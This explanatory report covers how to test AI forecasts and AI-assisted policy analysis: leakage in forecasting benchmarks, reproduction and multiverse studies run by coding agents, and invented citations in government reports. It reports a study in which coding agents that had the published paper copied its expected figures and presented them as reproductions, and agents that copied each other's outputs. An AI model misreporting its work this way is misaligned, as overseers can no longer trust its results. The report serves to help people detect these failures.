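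Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Models trained to reason at length produced explanations free of forbidden information 98.8% of the time, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models (0.086 against 0.064 in Brier score when they answered directly). In one of the obvious lapses, Gemini 2.5 Flash put the chance that any country would join NATO in 2023 at 100% and cited ratifications it wasn't supposed to know about.

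To check whether the newer questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues looked at the early forecasts of Metaculus's human users, who scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a much smaller gap. They also compared two models on questions from late 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have known about, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. This is only one pair of models, but the result is hard to explain without leakage.

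To improve their systems, forecasting companies rerun them on past events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes this as wiping the bot's memory and giving it a snapshot of old data. The snapshot limits what the system can look up, but the underlying model may have already learned the outcome in training. The method is therefore sound only for events after the model's training cutoff, and the newest models have the fewest such events to test on.

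### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

ForecastBench asks language models about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, uses dataset questions, made by applying templates to series such as prices and conflict counts, and market questions, taken from sites where people forecast or bet on events. The Institute compares the models' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in earlier tournaments.

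In the first results, from 2024, language models were well behind expert forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters still led on both dataset and market questions in March 2026. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May, and in July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several had probably matched the superforecasters overall. Cassi AI's system performed best and was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

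"Parity" here means that the test didn't detect a difference. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The result is compatible with equal accuracy or with a modest lead for either side.

The superforecasters also haven't competed since 2024. The Institute estimates how they would have done on today's questions, and acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a human baseline fixed in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is right. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

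A stricter test is to compare forecasts with the market price. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current price, so a program that copied it would score fairly well. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had seen. Among those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better by more than chance could explain, given the number of comparisons. One of Cassi's systems and the superforecasters' median came closest. An official who can look up a market price may therefore gain little from either, but most of the questions a ministry asks have no betting market.

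### Live tournaments

Metaculus tests bots against people forecasting at the same time. It chooses the ten bots that did best on one set of questions and combines their forecasts on a different set, so that luck on the first set doesn't inflate the team's score. Ten professional forecasters also answer the second set, and the bots can't see their answers.

The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what actually happened, and zero means they did equally well. On a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the actual outcome 60%, the bots would score roughly −20 if they gave it 49%, and −1.25 if they gave it about 59%.

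| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a near-draw between a team of selected bots and a team of professionals (p = 0.935). Individually, the professionals still did better, taking the top four places and six of the top ten. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

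An AI also won the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, the first time one had won this seasonal contest. Hindustan Times reports that AIs took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and Hürriyet Daily News also reports that they took the top two. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours on the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

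The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against professionals. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and it gives the most points to entrants whose forecasts are closest for longest, which favours a program that can update constantly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, compares such wins to exhibition results. Trading profits need even more caution. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi, but this was the sixth-best return in the site's history, and news reports leave out traders who lost similar amounts.

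### One war, 42 questions

In March 2026, Li, Li and Zhou tested models on the early days of that year's war in the Middle East, which began after the models' training had ended (*When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, 2026). They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, partly from interviews with five people in the region, and gave the models only news published up to each moment. They then asked the models 42 questions whose answers could later be checked.

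The models' answers often focused on military costs, deterrence and supplies rather than political rhetoric. They were more reliable on economics and logistics, such as the effects of halting energy production, than on political signals among many governments. The forecasts changed over time from quick containment of the fighting to a longer conflict, so an official who asked only on the first day would have missed the revision.

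The researchers rightly describe this as a study of reasoning rather than a forecasting benchmark. All 42 questions are about one week of one war. If the fighting spreads, many of the answers change together, so a model could score well across the set from one correct guess.

### Why a fair comparison takes about 900 questions

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one has a Brier score 0.01 better than the other. The gap between them varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.15. The standard error of the average gap is 0.15 ÷ √n, where n is the number of questions. For a gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

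2 × 0.15 ÷ √n = 0.01, so √n = 30 and n = 900.

A gap of 0.01 matters, because a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points away from the true chance scores only 0.1² = 0.01 worse than one who is exactly right. With 42 questions, the gap would have to be about 0.046 to reach two standard errors.

Even a test with 900 questions would detect a true gap of 0.01 only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to enlarge it. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 1,800 questions. Related questions add less information. If the 900 come in groups of ten, each group about a single event, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they provide only as much information as about 320 unrelated questions.

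Metaculus's spring tournament had 99 shared questions, and the 95% confidence interval for its result ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Narrowing that to plus or minus one point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 tournaments of that size. At three tournaments a year, this would take more than four years, and the models in the first tournament would be long obsolete by then. Testers can ask more questions at once, but professional forecasters need time to answer them.

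### Advice has two branches

Ministers need to know what will happen if they pay a school grant and what will happen if they don't. Only one of these will occur. Suppose two models give the following chances that dropout falls next year:

| | If the ministry pays the grant | If it doesn't | Implied advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | Pay it |
| Model B | 60% | 80% | Don't pay it |

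Suppose two models give opposite advice on whether a ministry should pay a grant, although both forecast a 60% chance that dropout will fall if it does. If the ministry pays the grant and dropout falls, both models score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Repeating this test for a thousand grants that ministries paid wouldn't separate the models either, because they disagree only about what happens without a grant.

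Scoring cases with the grant and cases without it still isn't enough. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election to explain why. An opposition party may win because the economy is already bad, so its victory can predict a bad economy without causing one. The same could happen with the grant. Suppose half of all years are recession years, and governments pay the grant in 80% of those years and 20% of the others.

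| | Chance that dropout rises with the grant | Chance that it rises without |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | 60% | 70% |
| No recession | 10% | 20% |
| All years in which each happens | 50% | 30% |

The grant lowers the risk that dropout rises by 10 percentage points, whether or not there is a recession. But it is paid mostly in recession years, when dropout is more likely to rise, so dropout rises in 50% of years with the grant and 30% of years without it. A model that forecasts those percentages is perfectly calibrated, but a minister who reads them as the grant's effect will conclude that the grant increases dropout and cancel it.

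The model could instead make separate forecasts for recession and non-recession years and compare like with like. Ten such yes-or-no conditions would give 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but manageable for a program. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the model leaves out the condition that matters.

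A model that is accurate on ordinary questions may not be as accurate on even the simpler "if" questions. About a year before that article appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts there thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best human forecasters, and the Institute is working on a better measurement. It is also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how each choice turns out. Researchers can use the game to test whether a model confuses prediction with cause, though real governments may be harder to predict in ways the game leaves out.

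A good record on ordinary questions still gives the minister a reason to trust the model's estimate of whether a recession is coming or whether parliament will approve the money, provided the record covers similar questions over a similar period. Most of the evidence comes from questions that were settled within months, and a good record on one subject may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and counts this among their repeated underestimates of AI progress. One such surprise proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but a long run of errors in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance.

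### Trials, natural experiments and registered forecasts

Researchers can test a model by asking it to forecast the result of a randomised trial before that result is public, as they did with GPT-6 Astra in Vivalt's comparison. This is the most direct available test of whether a model can predict a policy's effect. But trials mostly cover programmes that officials can give to one family or village at a time, so success there is weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of interest rates or trade wars.

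A natural experiment occurs when a rule or an accident divides people almost as a lottery would. If only families below a certain income qualify for the grant, those just under the limit will be much like those just over it. A tester could ask the model to predict the difference in dropout between the two groups before the school records come out. The measured difference would apply only to families near the limit, and it would be wrong if families had understated their income to qualify. A mismatch between the forecast and the measured difference could therefore be the researchers' error rather than the model's.

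Officials can also register a forecast for each option before they decide, then score the forecast for the option they choose. A dated record prevents leakage and keeps anyone from quietly dropping the failures, as with GPS-Bench's pending predictions. For ordinary forecasts, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a good model. It publishes probabilities and reasoning from three AI companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and tracks how each question turns out. It also warns that the forecasts have different dates, which matters because later forecasters have seen more news.

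A lottery prevents governments from paying grants mainly in bad years, which registration alone does not. Suppose the ministry uses a lottery to choose which districts get the grant, and both models register their two probabilities for every district before the draw. If dropout falls in 40% of the districts without the grant, Model A will score 0.24 there and Model B 0.40. This gap reaches two standard errors after about 24 such districts, or more if a shared recession makes their dropout rates move together. The ministry would then know which model's advice on this grant to distrust.

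## Would an independent analyst reach the same result?

Most analyses that reach a minister can't be checked against a randomised lottery or a later event. For example, an analyst might compare last year's records from districts with and without a school grant, and report that the grant cut dropout by two percentage points. Nobody will ever observe the true figure, but another analyst can work through the same records and see whether they also get two points.

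### Rerun, rebuild or vary

A second analyst can do this in three ways, which the economists Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson set out in 2025.

To rerun the analysis, an analyst runs the ministry's own code on the ministry's data. If the result is again two points, the published number did come from those files. If it isn't, the cause may be as simple as a missing piece of software.

Rebuilding an analysis means writing a new program from the data and the written description of the method, without using the original code. This tests whether the description is complete. It also catches many coding errors, because two people working independently rarely make the same mistake.

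Varying an analysis means changing choices that a competent analyst could have made differently, such as whether to count a pupil who moves abroad as a dropout. The result may stay the same under these changes, or it may depend on one of the choices.

Rerunning and rebuilding are both kinds of reproduction. Varying the analytic choices becomes a multiverse analysis when the analyst tries every defensible combination of them. All three methods use the original data, so any fault in the data carries over into their results.

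### The debt study and its spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in *Growth in a Time of Debt* that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Paul Ryan in the US Congress, the British chancellor George Osborne and Olli Rehn of the European Commission all cited the paper, according to *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, an LSE blog post by Robert Pollin, a critic of the paper.

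Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, rechecked the calculation for the same 20 countries from 1946 to 2009 and got growth of 2.2% a year. They blamed the difference on coding errors, the exclusion of available data and how Reinhart and Rogoff had weighted the averages. The best-known coding error was a spreadsheet formula that skipped five of the countries.

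In an invented example, one country spends 19 years above the debt limit and grows by 2.5% a year, while another spends one year above it and shrinks by 7.5%. Weighting each country equally gives average growth of (2.5 − 7.5) ÷ 2 = −2.5%, while weighting each year equally gives (19 × 2.5 − 7.5) ÷ 20 = 2%.

Anybody who reran the original spreadsheet would have got −0.1% again, so access to the file helped because somebody read it. Only the skipped countries are plainly a mistake. An analyst could defend counting each country once, on the grounds that 19 years in one country aren't 19 independent observations. Part of the −0.1% figure therefore rested on a choice that readers didn't know about.

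The correction removed the claim that heavily indebted economies had typically stopped growing. It didn't settle whether debt slows growth, partly because slow growth also raises debt as a share of national income. The argument continued into the following January, when Pollin (2014) answered critics of the re-examination in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*.

Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger check, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, on 110 articles from leading journals. They found that more than 85% of the claims reproduced. When they varied the analyses, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. More experienced teams found lower robustness, so the answer depends somewhat on who checks.

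That project took Brodeur and 375 co-authors. *The Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up presented in May, covered 248 studies and needed more than a thousand researchers. Few ministries could find that many people to check their own analyses, which is why AI is attractive for this work.

### Can AI agents do the rerunning?

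A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it open files, run code, read the error messages and try again. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In a typical task, the agent has to report one coefficient to three decimal places. The researchers stripped titles, authors' names and saved results from the files, and the agents couldn't search the web.

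| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks with no answer because the agent couldn't get the code to work | 0% | 17.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised | 100% | 100% |
| The same, when the agent also has the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, with the paper and a prompt that favours its results | 70.0% | 60.0% |

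Much of the work was getting old research code to run. Such code often looks for a folder on its author's laptop or needs a package that isn't installed. Claude Code got past all of these problems, but Codex often stopped, even though the researchers had given it extra instructions for fixing them. With the same prompt as Claude Code, Codex scored only 47.2%.

These percentages don't measure how much of social science reproduces. Alizadeh and colleagues first dropped papers whose data or code were missing or whose code couldn't produce at least two of the published figures or tables. They then ran the remaining code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. The exceptions are the ten impossible tasks, for which the necessary data are unavailable. A perfect agent would therefore score 100% even if most published research were irreproducible.

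A different use for the rates is judging how likely an agent is to be right when it reports that a result doesn't reproduce. Suppose 10 of 100 published results really don't follow from their own files, and assume generously that the agent flags all 10. An agent with Claude Code's error rate would also wrongly flag about 6 of the 90 good results, so 10 of its 16 flags would be correct. With Codex's error rate, 10 of 44 would be correct. A person still has to check each flagged result, but checking 16 is much less work than checking 100.

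The agents could have scored well by remembering the papers, but memory probably explains little of the result. Claude Code could correctly name the title, authors, journal and year from the files for only 11.1% of the papers, and neither agent did noticeably worse on papers published after its training cutoff. Hiding the names was still worthwhile. On the social science papers in CORE-Bench, an older benchmark, both agents scored 100% with the names visible. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed them, Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5%.

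### Agents that already know the answer

The last two rows of the table matter most for anyone who wants to use an agent as an auditor. The right answer to the ten impossible tasks is "No Data". When the agents had only the data and code, each attempted these tasks three times and got all 30 attempts right.

Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test with the published paper in the folder. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex, because the paper helps explain what the files are for. But on the impossible tasks, Claude Code failed 11 of 30 attempts and Codex failed 3. When they failed, they tended to copy the expected number from the paper and present it as a reproduction.

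In a further test, the prompt told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose results that best matched the paper. A supervisor could easily write such an instruction in good faith. Codex failed 12 of the 30 attempts at impossible tasks, and Claude Code failed 9, down from 11 with the paper alone. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's drop to the prompt because its success rate was 70% in this test and 100% without the paper. But the agents in this test also had the paper, and that seems to have been enough to cause Claude Code's drop. Thirty attempts at ten tasks are too few to support further conclusions.

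The same prompt raised Codex's overall score from 62.1% to 74.1%, because the agent kept working on code it would otherwise have abandoned. Anyone comparing prompts by overall accuracy would have chosen this prompt, even though it made the agents invent results.

An official who asks an agent to "confirm that the grant reduced dropout by two points" makes the same mistake by revealing the expected result. It would be better to give the agent the data and code without the two-point figure and ask what result the code produces.

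### Rebuilding without the code

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of rebuilding the analyses in 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced. A language model described each paper's methods without the results and made blank copies of its tables. The agents received this description, the blank tables and the original data, and had to write new code to fill in the numbers.

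The best combination was GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, an open-source program for coding agents. It matched the original's sign on 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 75% for the worst combination. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. More than 80% of the best combination's coefficients also fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. The 91% and 80% figures exclude the coefficients it left blank, about one in seven.

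It also did better than Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the winner on SocSci-Repro-Bench. GPT-5.4 did much worse in another program, so the choice of program can matter as much as the choice of model. The best combination of model and program used far more computing than the others and cost the most.

When the rebuilt numbers were wrong, the most common reason was that the paper hadn't described what its authors did. In one dataset the code for Democrats was 200, which the paper never mentioned. One agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200. A human reader would have had to guess too. (A language model did this sorting of errors by cause, and human auditors agreed with only 33 of the 49 causes they checked, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

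Kohler and colleagues conclude that the code should count as the record of what researchers did, and the paper as the explanation of why. That seems right for government analysis too, because outsiders have to guess at details like the 200 when a ministry publishes only a description of its method.

One rebuild that disagrees with an analysis isn't enough to show that the analysis is wrong. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times each on 20 of the papers. Between runs of the same agent, 25–32% of the matched coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error, which is enough to change many conclusions. If a rebuilt estimate of the grant's effect is zero, the ministry should first check whether a second run also gives zero.

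### Trying every defensible choice

Even a perfect rebuild follows the original analyst's decisions, and other analysts might have decided differently. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) cites a study in which Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams of researchers the same data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams found that immigration lowered support, and others found that it raised it.

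A minister who commissions one of those teams sees only that team's answer. A single team can find the other answers by using multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016. The analyst lists each choice in the analysis and the defensible options for it, then runs every combination of options.

For the school grant, an analyst might choose between three definitions of dropout, two comparison groups and two reasonable periods, which makes 12 possible analyses. Suppose the grant reduces dropout in 8 of them, and the other 4 all use the only definition that doesn't count a move to a private school as dropping out. The ministry would then learn that the grant keeps children in state schools but may not keep more children in school.

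The success rate of 8 out of 12 depends on which options somebody thought of and how finely they divided them, so it isn't the probability that the grant works. If the analyst adds a fourth definition, nearly identical to the one that fails, the count becomes 8 out of 16 and the rate drops from 67% to 50%, although nobody has learned anything new. The pattern of failures therefore deserves more attention than the percentage.

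Somebody also has to decide which analytical choices are defensible. A multiverse full of bad analyses can make a sound result look fragile, and one that leaves out a defensible but inconvenient option can make a result look more robust than it is.

### 150 AI analysts and one investment fund

Running many analyses used to take a lot of labour. A study by Menkveld and colleagues (2024), in which 164 teams tested hypotheses about financial markets, took about 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao repeated its design with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours for $1,558. The agents were copies of Claude Code, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Each had to estimate six trends from the same ten years of trading records for one large American share fund.

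One of the six was whether trading volume had risen. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found that it had fallen by 4.6% a year. Both can be true, because higher share prices can raise the dollar value of trading even when fewer shares change hands. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so significance didn't help in choosing between them.

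Gao and Xiao measure disagreement by the interquartile range, the range spanned by the middle half of the estimates. For volume, it was 10.7 percentage points a year. Among agents that measured volume in the same unit, either dollars or shares, it was at most 0.25. The agents therefore did the work in almost the same way but disagreed about what "volume" means.

Next, two AI reviewers criticised each report, and the agents revised their work. If one approach were clearly best, review should have moved the agents towards it. After review, 42% changed what they measured, but the range of estimates changed by less than 11% on every question, and slightly more estimates moved away from the middle than towards it.

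Finally, the agents saw the five reports that the reviewers had rated highest. Among agents using the measures that became popular, the spread shrank by 80–99%. But the agents switched in both directions. On volume, 87% of those using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, agents should have switched mostly to that measure. Gao and Xiao reasonably call this imitation.

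### Ten published papers

Having 150 agents rediscover the same few choices is wasteful, so in their main study Gao and Xiao had a handful of agents do separate jobs:

1. One agent reproduces the published estimates. The others start only if it succeeds.
2. Another lists every choice in the analysis and the options for each, including options it suspects are wrong.
3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, selects the combinations to run, and decides how to test for significance before any new estimates exist.
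4. A fourth writes a program that runs every combination.
5. A fifth checks the program and sends it back if it finds a serious error.
6. Two more compare the decisive choices with what the paper's authors wrote about them, and put together the report.

A person approves the claim under test before the run and checks the final report. Across ten papers, the check on the program found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. In one case, an agent had presented an invalid procedure as a randomisation test.

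The papers came from the archive of a leading management journal. All ten reproduced. Gao and Xiao then ran 1,755 versions of them, at a median cost of $56 per paper. They also had a model from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the whole exercise without seeing the first results. Six of the papers show the range:

| Paper | Versions run | Same direction as published | Same direction and significant | The same, in GPT-5.6 Sol's repeat |
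|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 0% |

Paper C studies a policy that applied to whole areas, using data on smaller units within them. It reports a statistically significant effect (p < 0.001). Of the 176 versions, 168 show an effect in the same direction, and the median estimate is about 1.2 times the published one, but only 6 of the 176 are significant.

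The result depends on how the evidence was counted. For example, a study of a grant given to whole districts might cover 10,000 pupils in 20 districts. Pupils in the same district add less information than unrelated pupils, just as forecasting questions about the same event add less than unrelated questions. With a correlation of just 0.05 between pupils in the same district, the 10,000 carry as much information as about 385 unrelated pupils, and the true standard error is about five times the one calculated by treating all the pupils as unrelated.

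Paper C allowed for similarity within groups smaller than the areas where the policy applied. When the agents allowed for similarity within those areas instead, the p-value of the paper's own analysis rose to 0.150. In a test that reassigned the policy to other possible areas, the p-value was 0.305, so roughly three in ten reassignments produced an effect at least as large. GPT-5.6 Sol independently came to the same conclusion.

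The 95% agreement on direction isn't very reassuring either, because all 176 versions use the same places and years. If the areas with the policy happened to have a good year, that would affect the results of nearly every version.

Paper J shows the risk of relying on the survival rate. Almost half of its versions are significant in the published direction, the highest share in the table. But 90 of those 91 versions also show an "effect" before the action that supposedly caused it, so they probably aren't measuring the effect of that action.

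Papers H and I show how much the result can depend on which model does the checking. On H, the two models used different significance tests, both of which have defenders, and the share of versions that survived was 0% with one test and 38% with the other. On I, GPT-5.6 Sol did not adjust for the different trends that the groups already had before the policy. That was the adjustment that weakened the result, so the paper looked much sturdier without it. Overall, the two models reached the same verdict on six of the ten papers.

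Ten papers, only five of them drawn at random, are not enough to show how fragile published research is. The low rates also can't be compared with the 72% that Brodeur and colleagues found, because Gao and Xiao change several choices at once and often use a stricter significance test. No one yet knows how often the method raises a false alarm. Gao and Xiao suggest running it on results already known to be solid and on others with deliberate flaws. It would be sensible to do this before a ministry uses the method to overrule an analyst.

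A more robust finding is that five of the ten papers contained an explicit assurance contradicted by their own data, for instance that a particular choice made no difference. An official can ask to see the check behind such an assurance without running a multiverse analysis.

### What makes a second analysis independent

If ten analysts work independently and each has a 20% chance of making a certain mistake, all ten will make it about once in ten million cases. If they are ten copies of a model that makes the mistake on a fifth of problems, all ten will make it on the same fifth. In either case, when all ten make the mistake, the ministry sees ten matching reports.

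An agent's result is not independent if the agent copied it. Gao and Xiao ran each of their 150 agents in a separate computing environment because, in trial runs without this separation, agents had found and copied one another's outputs. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents that could see the published results often copied them. Telling agents not to look at the results is a weak safeguard. Kohler and colleagues also searched the agents' logs for forbidden files and the agents' code for numbers typed in by hand, and they reran any analysis where answers had leaked.

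Agents that never see each other's work can still agree because they share a model. In the pilot study, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of measures for market efficiency, and every Opus agent used another. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, and the range of estimates fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. Someone who had used only Codex agents would have thought the volume question had an uncontroversial answer.

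Using several different models helps to a limited extent. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line by the same standard method, whereas 58% of the human teams calculated relative changes, which no agent tried. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share such habits, which is also a problem when one AI reviews another's work. For a multiverse analysis, Gao and Xiao recommend pooling the options that several models suggest, because the options missing from one list had made results look more robust than they were. Adding a person who knows the subject would further improve the list.

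Errors in shared data are harder to avoid. If the ministry's records leave out families who claim no benefits, every rerun, rebuild and multiverse analysis will leave them out too, and even a thousand agents can agree on a figure that is wrong for the country. A shared assumption can cause the same problem. When governments pay grants mainly in recession years, an analysis that ignores recessions can make a helpful grant look harmful. If nobody lists "allow for recessions" among the options, all 12 versions of the analysis will have this flaw.

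The remaining check is to replicate the result with other data. For the grant, a university team could use school registers instead of benefit records, choose its own method, and submit its estimate before seeing the ministry's. Either estimate could still be wrong. But if both are about two points, a gap in the benefit records is unlikely to explain the result, because the registers include the children whose families never claimed.

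## How can an AI-written policy report be checked?

A university team can replicate the ministry's two-point estimate, but many reports that reach a minister contain no estimates of their own. They summarise other people's research in a few hundred sentences, with references so that a reader can trace each claim to its source. A language model can now write both the summary and the references, and it can get either wrong.

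### How a model invents a reference

A language model generates text a piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of what came before. A model working from memory writes references this way too, without looking up the paper. References follow a rigid pattern of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers, so convincing ones are easy to generate. If thousands of documents in the training text cite a paper, the most likely continuation is usually the correct reference. If only two or three cite it, the model may fill the pattern with details that are each plausible separately, such as an economist who studies school grants, a title like one of hers, and a journal that publishes such work.

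*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) collects results from tests of AI-generated citations. In a 2023 test, ChatGPT wrote literature reviews in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that didn't exist. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o invented about one citation in five, and nearly two-thirds were either invented or inaccurate in some detail. Newer models have since replaced all three. But GPT-4o also invented more references on specialised topics than on well-known ones, as one would expect if models fill gaps with invented references. Many policy reports are about specialised topics, and few of their readers would recognise a false title.

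Tools that search before they write avoid most of these invented citations. The tool queries a search engine or library database, puts the pages it finds into the prompt, and instructs the model to cite only those pages, so the title and link come from a real record. According to George, this design choice is more closely associated with lower rates of fabrication than any other.

Even when a reference is real, the model writes the claim attached to it and can get that claim wrong. Suppose a study covers villages where the ministry introduced a grant and built a school in the same year, and enrolment rose by two points. The report might cite the study as showing that grants raise enrolment by two points, although the new school may have caused some or all of the rise. The model may also have had access only to the study's abstract, or have attached a claim from its training data to the nearest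 relevant page. The link will still lead to a real study on the right subject, so a reader has to read the study to discover the mistake.

### Who found the errors

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published for comment on 10 April 2026, according to African News Agency (2026). Journalists at News24 then found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. At least six of its 67 references were invented, according to a letter from the civil rights group Article One, cited by iAfrica. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft that month, saying the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to end, according to ITWeb (2026).

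The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the computer system behind a welfare compliance scheme for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the 237-page report was "full of fabricated references" and alerted the media. The report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* describes letters showing that Deloitte did not at first tell the department that AI had caused the errors, then wrongly claimed to have done so. Deloitte refunded part of its fee. The department published a corrected version in October 2025 and had to correct that one in February 2026, according to the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

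A month after the first Australian correction, the Canadian outlet The Independent reported false citations in another Deloitte report, a 526-page document on health care for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte corrected the citations and reissued the report, according to iAfrica.

The White House's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, published in May 2025, cited studies that don't exist. The Washington Post found that dozens of its footnotes contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and a revised version appeared within hours. The marker is good evidence that somebody used ChatGPT, but a footnote with the marker can still cite a real study.

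In October and November 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published two reports with false sources. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious when several passages seemed inconclusive and the links didn't work. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* cites Der Spiegel's count of 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one report. One false link to Microsoft's website contained "APT29", although Microsoft calls that Russian hacker group Midnight Blizzard.

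ENISA told Der Spiegel that it had used AI only for "minor editorial revisions". If so, a model can introduce errors into a correct reference list while editing the text, and a checker needs to work from the final version. The change log in the corrected *Threat Landscape 2025* (ENISA, 2025) lists only "References edited" for both December 2025 and January 2026. A ministry that relied on the original can't tell from the log which claims to recheck.

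In the most recent case, in June 2026, the US health department invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy and required grantees to teach "body literacy", or how the body functions when healthy. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), some studies cited to support this requirement appear either not to exist or not to support the claims, which the court calls "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the grantees who sued, could not find five of the seven cited articles as cited. Two seemed entirely invented, and three had titles similar to those of real articles in other journals.

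Cooper (2026), in *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred the department from implementing the policy while the case continues, but declined to restore grants it had already ended. The citations were a small part of his reasoning, which also covered vague requirements, neglected evidence and an unexplained change of policy. The court has not yet reached a final judgment, and it did not find that the department had used AI.

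Journalists, academics and opposing lawyers exposed these errors, all after publication. These cases are probably a biased sample of what goes wrong. A journalist needs only one sentence to show that a paper doesn't exist, but needs several paragraphs and some knowledge of the subject to show that a real paper has been misused. Reports that misuse real sources are therefore less likely to make the news, even if they are more common.

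### Five questions in order

A checker should first confirm that each source exists. Software can do most of this by looking up the authors, title, journal and year in library databases. It needs to compare all four, because a program that accepts a similar title would have passed three of the health department's faulty citations. A person then has to search for anything the software couldn't find, because databases omit many books and government reports, and a link may fail after a website is reorganised.

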